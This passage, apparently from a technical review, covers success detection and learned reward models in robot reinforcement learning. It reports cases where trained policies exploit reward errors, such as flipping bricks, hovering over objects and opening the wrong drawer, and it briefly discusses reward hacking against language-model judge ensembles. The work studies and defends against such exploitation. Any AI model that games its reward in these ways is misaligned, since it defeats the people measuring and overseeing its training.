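Gumbsch and colleagues compared several sources of reward on four simulated tabletop tasks. Policies trained on the true outcome peaked at only 60% to 80% success, and most of the vision-language rewards produced policies that hardly ever succeeded. Rewriting the instruction improved success by up to 40%. In a task where the robot pushed a mug under a coffee machine, the policy trained with the rewritten instruction came close to matching the one trained on the true outcome. Rewriting also helped with a second reinforcement learning method.

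Making the detector more thorough did not help. The original detector took five frames as input and output a single digit. Policies got worse when the detector received the whole video or only the last frame, or when it had to explain its answer. A model four times as large brought no substantial gain.

Demo2Reward was also tested on a real arm that already held a lid and had to place it on a pot. After about 100 training episodes, success averaged over three runs was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about equal to that from training on the true outcome. The robot didn't have to grasp anything, so the result is stronger evidence for the method in general than for its use in grasp detection.

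Lin and colleagues had taken the preference for missed successes much further in 2019. Their reward was positive only if the robot's camera image exactly matched an image of the goal. This misses practically every success, so on its own it would be as useless as a detector that always answers 0. They solved this by changing the goal after the attempt. If the robot tried to push a rope into one shape but produced another, the program also stored the attempt as a success at making the second shape. In their tests, this worked about as well as a reward based on the true state.

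An exact match can be a false success when a hand hides the object, because a full and an empty hand can then produce the same image. Lin and colleagues argue that an exact match can never be a false success, which is correct if the image determines the state of the scene.

### Does accuracy on recorded episodes predict training results?

Testing a detector on recorded episodes takes far fewer resources than training a robot with it, so it would be useful if accuracy in the test predicted the result of training. The best evidence that it does is the correlation of 0.83 that Lee and colleagues found in simulation. They got a range of accuracies by saving one reward model at several stages of the model's training and including the untrained base model.

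The test conditions favour a high correlation, because the versions probably ranged from poor to good and the test episodes came from the same tasks as the training. The matching result on a real arm adds little evidence, because it covers only two reward models, and their order would match by chance half the time.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) make the opposing case in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. As Luo and colleagues summarise it, low prediction error need not imply low regret after optimisation, where regret is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. In the grasping example, if hovering makes up 0.05% of the initial episodes and scores 0.98 instead of 0, it adds only about 0.0005 to the detector's average error. A policy trained without any penalty would still end up hovering every time, which is the greatest possible regret.

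The two results are compatible because the correlation describes what usually happens across a set of models, while Fluri and colleagues' result is about what low error can guarantee. A laboratory choosing a detector needs to know how often exceptions to the correlation occur, and the evidence from real robots is less encouraging than the evidence from simulation.

Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, tested five versions of the reward model Robometer on a real arm. One was the original, and they adapted the other four with extra failures from different sources: a person guiding the arm by hand, the robot's own policy, videos of people doing the task, and a simulation of the scene. They used each version to train a policy on three tasks (removing a lid, pouring and stacking cups), which gave 15 reward-task pairs. They also tested every version on recorded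 episodes that people had scored.

Success after training had a correlation of 0.24 with how well the model detected success on the recordings (AUROC) and 0.40 with how well it ranked whole episodes. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

Fifteen pairs are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If the pairs are treated as independent, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with true values from about −0.1 to almost 0.8. Each success rate came from only 20 trials, and the resulting noise alone would weaken any measured correlation. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues had also used the recorded episodes to choose how much extra data to give most of the adapted models, which probably removed some of the worst models from the comparison.

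The one reward that made the robot much worse also did badly on the recordings. In the cup-stacking task, some cups were already stacked at the start, and the original Robometer reported about 50% progress before the robot had moved any of them. Training with it reduced success from 45% to 5%, even though a person supplied a separate success label for each episode. None of the other 14 pairs did badly both on the recordings and in training.

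Among the better reward models, scores on recorded episodes poorly predicted policy success. In the pouring task, the model adapted with simulated failures gave scores close to the original's on the recorded episode examined, but its policy succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 35% for the original's. Averaged over the three tasks, the policies trained with each of the four adapted models succeeded in 60% to 73% of trials, compared with 40% for those trained with the original.

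More failures did not always improve the reward model. Robometer did better on the recordings after training on ten of the policy's own episodes per task, but with twenty it did worse than the original model. Training also ran longer with more data, so the extra examples may not have caused the decline.

Research on language models has produced similar results. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found that a reward model's accuracy had only a weak positive relationship with the quality of the policy trained with it, and that models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers one reason. During training, a reward model scores only what the current policy produces, so its accuracy on very different outputs may be misleading.

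RoboReward 8B came first on Lee and colleagues' benchmark of real robot episodes and trained useful policies on their real arm. It produced no useful policies in Gumbsch and colleagues' simulated tasks, whether they used its ratings directly, rescaled them or converted them to yes or no. Gumbsch and colleagues suspect that a model trained on videos of real robots transfers poorly to simulated images.

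Accuracy on recorded episodes is a reasonable test for rejecting a broken detector, but it is weak evidence for choosing between two good ones. It is more informative when the recordings come from the policy that the laboratory is about to train, because training will reweight those episodes. Even then, an overall accuracy figure can hide a small group of failures that the detector scores very highly.

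### When the rule itself is wrong

Even when the measurements are perfect, a policy can exploit a wrong reward formula just as easily as it can exploit a detector's mistakes. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The simulator supplied the exact position of both bricks, so nothing depended on a camera.

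A reward for the finished stack alone taught the arm nothing, because random movements practically never produced one. Popov and colleagues therefore added rewards for intermediate steps:

| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fingers around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

A further version also increased the reward smoothly as the fingers approached the brick and as the brick approached its target.

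The 3 cm rule was meant to detect a grasp, on the assumption that a brick can be that high only if the arm is holding it. In one early version, the program calculated this reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. Popov and colleagues don't say where the point was, but if it was near the underside, flipping the brick would have raised the point without a grasp.

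Two other versions also failed. In one, the arm learned a grip that earned the grasping reward but was unsuitable for stacking. In the other, it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

The reweighting rule applies to these errors too. A flipped brick that earns the same 0.25 as a lifted one scores far higher than a brick that stays on the table, so training makes flipping more frequent. Flipping is also probably easier to discover than grasping. An engineer who sees the arm flipping bricks can correct the faulty reference point in the formula, but there is no equivalent line to edit when a vision-language model counts a hovering hand as a successful grasp. Rewriting the model's instruction or adding training examples may fix one mistake while introducing another.

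With the corrected rewards, the arm learned the complete task. Popov and colleagues also trained it without the intermediate rewards. They started each training episode at a random point along a successful attempt by an already trained policy, so the arm sometimes began with the brick almost in place. Rewarding only the finished stack was then enough, and every training run produced a reliable policy.

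## Policies that learn to act on the wrong object

An exploit is harder to notice when the policy also gets better at its task than when it obviously fails, as the arm that flipped Lego bricks instead of stacking them did. In *CriticHack*, published in October 2026, Luo and colleagues trained robot policies on learned reward models and measured the results without relying on those models. The policies succeeded more often, but they also performed the requested action on the wrong object more often.

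### Two tasks, three outcomes

In the drawer task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The distractor is the upper drawer, which starts partly open. In the stacking task, the arm has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. The distractor is another cube, either blue or almost the same red. Only the stacking task involves picking up an object, so the drawer results are evidence about reward models in general rather than about grasp detection.

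A program gives each episode one of three labels, using the simulator's exact record of positions and contacts:

- Success: the robot completes the requested task.
- Wrong-object failure: the requested task fails, and the robot either opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further or stacks the decoy.
- Other failure: anything else, such as an arm that never moves a drawer.

A stacked cube counts as a success only if it touches the block and not the gripper for the last three control steps, so a cube the robot is still holding doesn't count. The reward models receive only camera images and the instruction.

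The policies are diffusion policies, which refine random noise in several steps into a short series of movements. Each training run had 40 rounds of 126 episodes, or 5,040 in all. In most runs the reward was Robometer's success probability for the last of eight frames, and in some it was RoboReward-8B's rating. In the control runs, Luo and colleagues trained the same initial policy in the same way but took the reward from the simulator. For the drawer task, this control reward was the distance the middle drawer had opened, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1.

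### Better at the task, and worse

The main initial policy for the drawer task, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows how further training changed these rates, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
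| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Robometer with step cost | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| True drawer opening (control) | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the five control runs. The average difference between the two groups was 9.2 ± 3.8 points. Luo and colleagues then added three more runs of each kind, and the difference over all eight pairs was 8.3 ± 3.3 points.

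The gain in success also looks better than it was, because an episode counts as a success even if the robot also opens the upper drawer. Over the eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, and episodes in which the robot opened both drawers made up about half of that increase. In the control runs, these episodes made up only about a quarter of a 14.5-point increase.

The runs with a step penalty used the reward formula from the wrong-bowl experiment, where Robometer had produced no false successes. The formula applies a penalty at every step until the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer episodes, 89% of wrong-object failures passed that threshold, but only 73% of real successes did. The wrong-object failures that passed also did so sooner, after an average of 236 of 300 steps compared with 295 for real successes, so they received a smaller total penalty.

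Luo and colleagues also trained a different initial policy on a second cabinet layout. Its success rate rose by 8.4 ± 3.6 points. Its wrong-object failures rose by 3.8 ± 3.0 points, which was 5.3 ± 2.8 points more than in the control runs. This policy had already received some training on both reward models, so it is a less clean starting point. Across five runs, a comparison of the same test episodes before and after training found that 302 other kinds of failure became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Both increases therefore came mainly from attempts that had previously failed in some other way.

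### The same policies on a real arm

To test whether the effect was limited to simulation, Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a Franka Research 3 arm in front of a full-size copy of the cabinet. They used the main initial policy, three policies trained with Robometer and three from the control runs. None received further training on the real robot. Each trained policy made 40 attempts and the initial policy made 120, in random order within each round.

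| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Control | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 9, 11 and 9 times in 40 attempts each, and the three control policies did so 3, 5 and 4 times. The rate of wrong-object failures was 14.2 percentage points higher with Robometer, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. The size of the effect is quite uncertain, but its direction is well supported, and Luo and colleagues chose this comparison before the first attempt. The difference in success between the two groups is too small to distinguish from chance.

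### How a good AUROC hid the problem

On the initial policy's 512 drawer episodes, Robometer's AUROC for distinguishing successes from all failures was 0.850, which would probably have reassured a laboratory testing it before training. Its AUROC for distinguishing successes from wrong-object failures alone was 0.539, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.63, so it may have been doing no better than guessing on those.

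The two figures are compatible because AUROC is an average over all pairs of one success and one failure. It can therefore be split by type of failure:

A = λA_w + (1 − λ)A_o

A_w is the AUROC against wrong-object failures, A_o is the AUROC against other failures, and λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The initial policy had 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so λ = 72/424 = 0.17. With A_o = 0.914,

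A = 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

The overall figure, A, hardly depends on wrong-object failures. It would be 0.76 if every wrong-object failure had scored above every success (A_w = 0), and 0.93 if the model had separated the two perfectly.

On the second layout, Robometer ranked the wrong drawer above the right one. Over almost 21,000 episodes from the initial policy and policies at various stages of training, A_w was 0.372, but A was 0.813. Of the 16 highest-scoring episodes, 13 were wrong-object failures.

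A rising success rate gives false reassurance because wrong-object failures can rise with it. On the main layout, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all episodes. Under the reweighting rule, an outcome initially becomes more common if it scores above the overall mean, so both should increase. Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial episodes until the average reward had risen as much as it did in training. This increased success by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2, compared with measured increases of 10.0 and 10.2. They made this calculation after training, so it supports the explanation but was not a forecast. It may have underestimated the increase in wrong-object failures because the policy learned new behaviour, which reweighting old episodes can't produce.

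Robometer seems to have accepted the wrong drawer because it uses the instruction to identify the kind of task but does not use the drawer's name. When Luo and colleagues replaced the instruction with "pick up the cup", its average scores fell below 0.02. RoboReward-8B has the same weakness. When the instruction named the top drawer, its average rating was 4.91 for episodes that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 for those that opened the top one.

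Similar errors occur even with objects that look much less alike than two drawers. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), the robot was instructed to put an onion in a pot. It moved an egg to the pot and left the onion on the table, and RoboReward-8B rated this 5 out of 5. By contrast, Liang and colleagues show an episode where Robometer's progress score stayed low while the robot smoothly grasped the wrong object. These few examples can't show how often either model makes this error.

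### Forecasts for the stacking task

If the explanation is right, the initial policy's episodes should be enough to predict whether training will increase wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues tested this on the stacking task by recording a prediction for each of three cube arrangements before training on it.

The initial stacking policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the red target and half the decoy. It chose a cube mainly by position, so when the two cubes swapped places, it usually stacked the other one. The cubes stood in two positions, here called A and B. These were Robometer's average scores for completed stacks when the decoy was nearly red:

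| Starting position of the stacked cube | Target | Near-red decoy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Taking a cube from B instead of A raised the score by 0.15 to 0.18, while taking the right cube instead of the wrong one raised it by only 0.03 to 0.06. Training on these scores should therefore teach the policy to take whatever is at B. This led to three predictions:

- With the target at A and the near-red decoy at B, training should increase wrong-object failures.
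- With the target at B and the near-red decoy at A, it should not, because the higher-scoring position now holds the target.
- With the target at A and a decoy at B that is sometimes near-red and sometimes blue, it should not either. Stacking the blue cube from B scored only 0.17. Since the policy makes much the same choice of position for both decoys, this large loss outweighs the small gain from taking the near-red cube.

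All three predictions were correct. The table shows the share of test episodes that ended with the decoy on the block.

| Arrangement | Before training | After training with Robometer |
|---|---|---|
| Target at A, near-red decoy at B | 20% | 69% |
| Target at B, near-red decoy at A | 18% | 0% |
| Target at A, near-red or blue decoy at B | 18% | 0% |

The figures after training combine three runs per arrangement, each tested on 128 episodes per decoy colour. In the control runs, which rewarded only a true stack of the target, wrong-object failures fell to zero in every arrangement. In the first row's arrangement, the difference between Robometer and the control was 68.8 points, with an interval of about ±8 points. In the other two arrangements, Robometer training raised success to 88% and 84%. The same reward model therefore produced either a good policy or a very bad one, depending on how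 the cubes were arranged.

These forecasts needed some knowledge of how the policy behaved. On the drawer task, Luo and colleagues compared wrong-object failures with the average of all episodes, because opening the wrong drawer could replace any other outcome. On the stacking task, they compared decoy stacks only with target stacks, because the policy was choosing between two positions. The overall average would have given two false alarms there. With the target at B, for example, decoy stacks scored higher than the average episode (0.52 versus 0.34), but training eliminated them.

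Luo and colleagues also ran 20 smaller experiments in which the policy stayed fixed and training only chose which of 24 noise patterns it started from. Some used LIV, an older model that scores how well the final image matches the instruction. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 runs, including runs on both tasks and with both reward models. Across 26 combinations of run and decoy colour, the predicted and measured changes had a rank correlation of 0.89. In two of the Robometer drawer runs, the policy settled on the highest-scoring patterns, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64. Successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, so a laboratory monitoring success would at least have noticed a problem.

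### A check before training

The same reasoning gives a test that a laboratory can run before it trains anything:

1. Run the initial policy once on the test conditions.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every episode with the reward model under consideration.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the episodes they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make wrong-object failures more common.

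In the *CriticHack* experiments, the check took 120 to 512 episodes, or between 2% and 10% of the 5,040 in one training run. It was correct for all nine combinations of task, initial policy and reward that Luo and colleagues trained in full, predicting an increase in five and no increase in four. Seven of the nine predictions came before training. These results are encouraging, but the nine tests aren't independent, because they come from two tasks and share most of their initial policies.

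The check predicts the direction of a change better than its size. On the main drawer layout, wrong-object failures scored 0.29 above the average with plain Robometer and only 0.07 above it with the step-cost version, but each reward produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than the control.

The labels in step 2 must come from something other than the reward model. A simulator can supply them automatically, but on a real robot a person has to watch the videos, which is realistic for 120 episodes but much less so for every episode of every training run. Luo and colleagues scored the videos of the initial policy's 120 attempts on the real arm. Wrong-object failures had an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts. The check would therefore have given a clear warning from real images too, although only 10 of those attempts were wrong-object failures.

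The check's larger weakness is that it covers only failures that the initial policy already produces and that somebody has thought to label. In these experiments, wrong-object failures made up 8% to 20% of the initial episodes. A much rarer exploit might not appear in the test episodes. If it did, grouping it under a label such as "other failure" would average its high score with those of many harmless misses. The same reasoning applies to other failures that look like success, so a laboratory could add a label for each one it can anticipate.

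### Putting the other objects back

Shortening the training run does little to help when the check gives a warning. On the second drawer layout, wrong-object failures rose by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20 and 3.8 after 40. Changing how the instruction enters the score didn't work either. Luo and colleagues subtracted each episode's score for opening the top drawer from its score for opening the middle one. The result ranked successes below wrong-object failures about four times out of five, because the model scored episodes that opened the right drawer even higher when the instruction named the wrong one.

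Labels can solve the problem. A small classifier trained on 384 labelled drawer episodes raised success on the second layout by 15.8 ± 3.6 points over six runs, without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score did not help further. The general reward model was therefore unnecessary for a single task with a few hundred labels.

Luo and colleagues' other remedy, the re-rendered reward, needs no success labels. After each episode, a program redraws the eight frames that Robometer would normally receive. For each frame, it restores the simulator to that moment, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, and renders a new image. The robot and the named objects stay where they were. Robometer then scores the new images with the original instruction.

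If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new images show both drawers closed, so there is little to reward. If it stacked the decoy, they show nothing on top of the block. Average scores for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19 on the drawer task and from 0.67 to 0.01 on the stacking task. Scores for successes hardly changed, because the new images still showed the target object in the right place.

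Luo and colleagues tried this reward on the stacking task, in the setup where Robometer had been so harmful. Three training runs each ended with no decoy stacks in 128 test episodes, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the drawer task, three runs raised success by 14.1 ± 4.1 points and changed wrong-object failures by 1.9 ± 3.7 points, almost the same as training on the true drawer opening. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 attempts, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training, a difference of 13.3 ± 10.0 points. Success rates were about equal.

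Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, the program redrew the images without moving anything back, and training again produced many wrong-object failures, including 91 decoy stacks out of 128 in one run. The benefit therefore comes from moving the objects back, not from redrawing the images. In the second, the program gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, and the drawer policy's successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512. This rule would have rejected 85 of the 88 original successes because the arm had nudged another drawer slightly.

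The method needs a simulator because it uses the original position of every object, moves some objects without disturbing the rest, and renders the scene again. A recording from a real camera doesn't allow this. A laboratory can still train the policy in simulation and transfer it to a real arm, as was done for the real-arm tests, if it can build a close enough copy of the scene.

But a simulator that records every position can often measure success directly, and the re-rendered reward did no better than a reward based on the true drawer opening. The re-rendered reward's advantage is that people only have to list the objects named in the instruction, instead of writing a success rule for each task. It also doesn't correct some other errors, since a hand hovering in front of the target would look the same after the program had moved everything else back. If the robot has to push an unnamed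 obstacle aside first, restoring the obstacle could make a real success look impossible.

### How common the problem might be

The experiments show that wrong-object failures can grow unnoticed, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in practice. Full training covered only two tasks, with three to eight runs for most rewards, and the tests on a real arm covered only the drawer. The set-ups also made the mistake easy to learn, because half of the stacking demonstrations showed the robot stacking the decoy and the upper drawer was already partly open. If a policy rarely touches the wrong object at the start, training has less of that behaviour to amplify.

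Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on failures in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the scene. Such examples are still uncommon, even in work designed to supply failures that training data lacks. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues improved Robometer using simulated failures from seven kinds of scripted error, including a gripper that never closes, an early release and a missed target position, but none in which the robot picks up the wrong object.

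## Combining sensors and auditing the success signal

Robometer and RoboReward-8B both gave high scores to robots that opened the wrong drawer, so requiring the two models to agree would not have stopped a policy from learning that mistake. A second detector removes only the false successes it classifies as failures, so it is most useful when it measures something different from the first, such as contact instead of appearance.

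### Two detectors that must agree

Suppose that a finger-gap sensor detects 95% of real grasps and passes 5% of failures, while a camera classifier detects 90% and passes 4%. A program counts an attempt as a success only if both report one. If their errors are independent, the combined false positive rate is

0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2%

and the combined true positive rate is

0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%.

For a policy that succeeds in 2% of attempts, requiring the camera classifier to detect success as well raises precision from 28% to about 90%. This leaves 14.5% of real grasps unrewarded, but the higher precision is usually worth it in training. Accepting an attempt when either detector registers success would instead detect 99.5% of real grasps but accept 8.8% of failures.

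If the errors are not independent, the combined false positive rate can be anywhere from 0 to 4%. For two detectors with false positive rates f₁ and f₂, whose errors on failed attempts have a correlation of ρ, it is

f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

A correlation of only 0.3 raises the rate from 0.2% to 1.5%. Adding a sensor doesn't guarantee different errors. In simulation, Bedi added force readings to the joint-data detector for false successes, and the results did not measurably change.

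### How training finds the shared errors

Suppose 2% of failures are firm grasps of the wrong object, and these pass the finger-gap sensor and the camera classifier, separately and together, as often as real grasps do. The detectors' separate false positive rates are still 5% and 4%, and their other errors are independent. The wrong-object grasps that pass both detectors make up 0.02 × 0.855, or 1.7%, of all failures. Other failures add about 0.1%, so the combined false positive rate is 1.8%, nine times the rate for independent errors.

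Now suppose that a policy starts with 10% real grasps, 1.8% wrong-object grasps and 88.2% other failures. Real and wrong-object grasps receive the same average reward, so training under the reweighting rule multiplies their shares by the same factor. If training eliminated all other failures, the policy would grasp the right object in 85% of attempts and the wrong one in 15%. The only remaining failures would be wrong-object grasps, which tend to fool both detectors, so the combined false positive rate would be 85.5% even though neither detector had changed. If the wrong object were easier to reach, the policy would probably choose it even more often.

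Combining two detectors works much better if one recognises the failures that the other rewards. On their second drawer layout, Luo and colleagues multiplied Robometer's score by the output of their small trained classifier. Using this product as the reward raised success by 7.1 ± 2.7 points and reduced wrong-object failures by about 4.4 points compared with Robometer alone. Wrong-object failures made up 156 of the 256 episodes that Robometer scored highest, but only 10 of the 256 with the highest product.

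The classifier contributed most, since training with it alone produced equally good policies. Three-quarters of its training episodes came from policies used earlier in the project. Some of those policies had been trained on a learned reward, so the classifier's training data probably included the mistakes that such rewards encourage.

Adding more detectors of the same kind has diminishing returns. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse averages of scores from several language models. If J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

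σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more judges cannot reduce it below 0.5σ². *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the average score of four evaluators. The model's accuracy on maths problems rose and then fell, while the reward kept increasing.

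Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every judge scores an attempt 0.3 too high, the scores are identical to those accurate judges would give an attempt that really is 0.3 better. Disagreement can therefore help people find some errors, but when the judges agree, a laboratory still needs evidence from outside the group of detectors to show that a success is real.

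### What touch adds before the lift

*When Does Touch Matter?* (2026) reports that a robot hand relying on vision alone often detects a bad grasp only when the lift fails, and then repeats the attempt. Touch sensors can warn of a bad grasp before the robot lifts the object.

In *The Feeling of Success*, Calandra, Owens and colleagues (2017) tested this with a two-finger gripper that had a GelSight sensor on each finger. Each sensor has a soft gel with a reflective coating, and behind the gel are coloured lights and a small camera. The gel takes the shape of whatever presses against it, and the camera records the deformation.

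The robot made 9,269 grasps of 106 objects, varying the position, angle and force. A neural network received images taken before the grasp and once the fingers had closed, and predicted whether the gripper would still hold the object two seconds after the lift. The table gives its accuracy on objects not in the training data, where chance accuracy was 61.8%.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Colour camera | 68.8% |
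| Depth camera | 73.2% |
| Touch | 75.6% |
| Colour camera and touch | 77.8% |

Touch alone did better than either camera. Most of the training labels also came from the gel sensors, through a classifier that judged whether they were still in contact with an object after the lift. A fault in the gel could therefore affect both the prediction and the label.

Adding touch also helped when the robot acted on the predictions. The robot closed its gripper at random positions near the object and lifted only if the predicted chance of success exceeded 0.9. On 12 new objects with ten trials each, it succeeded in 94% of lifts with vision and touch, compared with 80% with vision alone. With vision alone, it sometimes lifted when one finger wasn't touching the object, which never happened with both senses. Most trials needed two or three grasps before the lift, but one needed 45.

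Touch-based predictions can also be false positives. The predictor in *Tactile Model O* (2019) recognised 98% of good grasps but predicted success for 18% of bad ones.

Calandra's laboratory repeated the comparison with a four-fingered hand and newer fingertip sensors, which also record sound, pressure and acceleration. For *Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning for Dexterous Grasp Stability*, Nakahara, Buvailik and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 grasps of 200 objects. Their network used three seconds of data from before the lift to predict the outcome for unfamiliar objects, and was 83.6% accurate with touch and 79.6% without. The benefit of touch disappeared when they reduced each touch image to its average colour, so it depended on the pattern of contact.

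In a later test, the robot opened its hand before lifting and tried another grasp if the predicted chance of success was 0.95 or less, up to six grasps in all. Each method made 200 lifts of 20 new objects.

| Rule for lifting | Success per lift | Success per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with touch | 82.0% | 59.2% |
| Prediction without touch | 71.5% | 54.8% |
| Always lift | 49.5% | 49.5% |
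| Accept a quarter of grasps at random | 47.5% | 38.2% |

The last column counts an episode as a failure if the robot refused all six grasps. By that measure, touch added only 4.4 points instead of 10.5. Which figure matters depends on whether dropping an object is worse than abandoning an attempt. Touch also didn't fully solve the problem of weight, since success was only 40% to 60% on the three heaviest objects.

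### Touch after the lift, and touch as a reward

Predicting a lift is harder than judging its result. Nakahara and colleagues labeled their 10,000 grasps with a program that counted a success if the object had risen by at least 5 cm in the camera's view. If the program couldn't find the object, for example because the hand hid it, it used finger positions to label the grasp. People then checked the images from every attempt. The program had reported 4,776 successes, of which 415 were false, and had missed 351 of the 4,712 real ones.

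Detectors trained on the corrected labels did much better:

| Evidence used after the lift | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Joint data | 97.75% |
| Joint data, touch images and contact sound | 98.60% |
| All of these and an external camera | 99.14% |

Detection from joint data alone was very accurate, probably because an object in the hand keeps the fingers from reaching their commanded positions. Adding the other sensors still removed more than half of the remaining errors. But the grasps were random, and no policy had trained on any of these detectors, so the figures don't show how the detectors would handle exploits that a policy learns. People judged the outcome from images, which can mislead when the hand covers the object.

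*TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses touch as a reward. Its model estimates how far the task has progressed from maps of how the surfaces of two fingertip sensors deform. The researchers trained it on successful attempts, successes played partly in reverse, and failures, which were always scored zero. A real arm trained with only a person's success labels picked up a cube in 37% of attempts. Adding the touch score raised this to 97%.

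In a simulated gear assembly, a visual reward stopped rising once the gripper reached the object, while the touch reward kept rising until the gear was in place. Using both rewards sped up training. This fits the limits of each sensor, since a camera can guide the hand to an object before touch can detect it.

The real-arm policies learned from 180 recorded attempts and did not practise on the robot during training, so they could not discover new ways to produce a promising touch pattern. A model trained on placing a box also gave useful rewards for placing a can, without further training. This suggests that a policy rewarded on touch alone would be rewarded for picking up the can even when the instruction named the box.

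### Listening for a dropped object

Sound can reveal a failure that happens outside the camera's view. Inceoglu, Aksoy and colleagues (2020), in *FINO-Net*, recorded 229 attempts by a two-armed Baxter robot to push, pour, stack or place objects, of which 147 failed. A camera in the robot's head recorded colour and depth, and a microphone on its body recorded sound. The network then classified each attempt as a success or failure. The reported percentages correspond to 72 test recordings:

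| Input | Correct out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Colour | 61 |
| Depth | 61 |
| Sound | 63 |
| Colour and depth | 64 |
| Colour, depth and sound | 71 |

Sound helped more than depth, probably because a falling object makes an abrupt noise, while a few sampled images can miss the fall. Sound helped a different network less on the same recordings, raising the number it got correct from about 65 to 68. These results are probably optimistic because the test set was small and Inceoglu and colleagues reported the highest score from each training run. In 2023, *Multimodal Detection and Identification of Robot Manipulation Failures* added 99 recordings and labels for the type of failure.

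A microphone doesn't help with every failure. A gripper closing on nothing and a soft toy landing on a cloth both make little noise. A firm grasp of the wrong object may sound exactly like a firm grasp of the right one.

### Moving the object to test the grasp

A robot can also gather better evidence by acting. Gao and colleagues give the example of a small push, which can show how an object responds to force. After a grasp, the usual checks are to lift the object higher, turn it, shake it or look at it from another side.

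| Check | What it helps to rule out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lift higher and hold | An object still resting on the table, or slipping slowly | A few seconds |
| Turn the gripper | An object balanced on the fingers | Time and some drops |
| Shake | A weak grip | Time, more drops and possible damage |
| Look from another side | An empty hand in front of the object | A second camera or an extra arm movement |

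*GRASPA 1.0* (2020), a benchmark for robot arms, requires the robot to lift an object 15 cm and hold it for five seconds before a separate stability test. *SpectGRASP* (2021) describes a stricter sequence in which the robot lifts the object 20 cm, turns it 90 degrees in each direction and shakes it for ten seconds. The sequence stops as soon as the object falls, so bad grasps usually take less time to test.

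A shake test can reveal some weak grasps that a lift test misses. *2D and 3D Grasp Planners for the GET Asymmetrical Gripper* (Goldberg, Ransing and colleagues, 2026) compared five combinations of gripper and planning method, with 20 trials each. The robot lifted the object in 76 of the 100 trials, but dropped 8 of those objects during a shake test. For the weakest standard gripper and planner, success fell from 50% after the lift to 40% after the shake. For the best combination, it fell from 100% to 95%.

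Shaking every grasped object adds many hours to a large training run. If half of QT-Opt's 580,000 attempts had ended with an object in the gripper, shaking each one for ten seconds would have taken about 800 robot hours, as long as the original data collection. A laboratory could instead shake a random sample of reported successes to estimate how many were weak grasps.

A yes-or-no result also discards information. *Tactile Regrasp* (2018) describes a four-second shake test that scores a grasp 1 if it survives and between 0 and 0.5 if it fails, depending on how long it lasted. In *PoseIt* (2022), people labelled firm grasps, slips and drops, which distinguishes an object that shifted from one that never moved.

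The success test should match the task. A robot that only has to move a ripe peach gently into a box doesn't need a grip that survives violent shaking, and a policy rewarded for passing such a test might learn to squeeze too hard. Lifting and shaking also can't rule out a firm grasp of the wrong object. That requires evidence of the object's identity, such as a camera image or its weight.

### Auditing reported successes during training

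Because any fixed set of checks can share a blind spot, people still need to examine some of what the robot is learning. A useful audit has these steps:

1. Stop updating the policy for long enough to collect its current episodes.
2. Draw a random sample from the episodes that the detector reports as successes.
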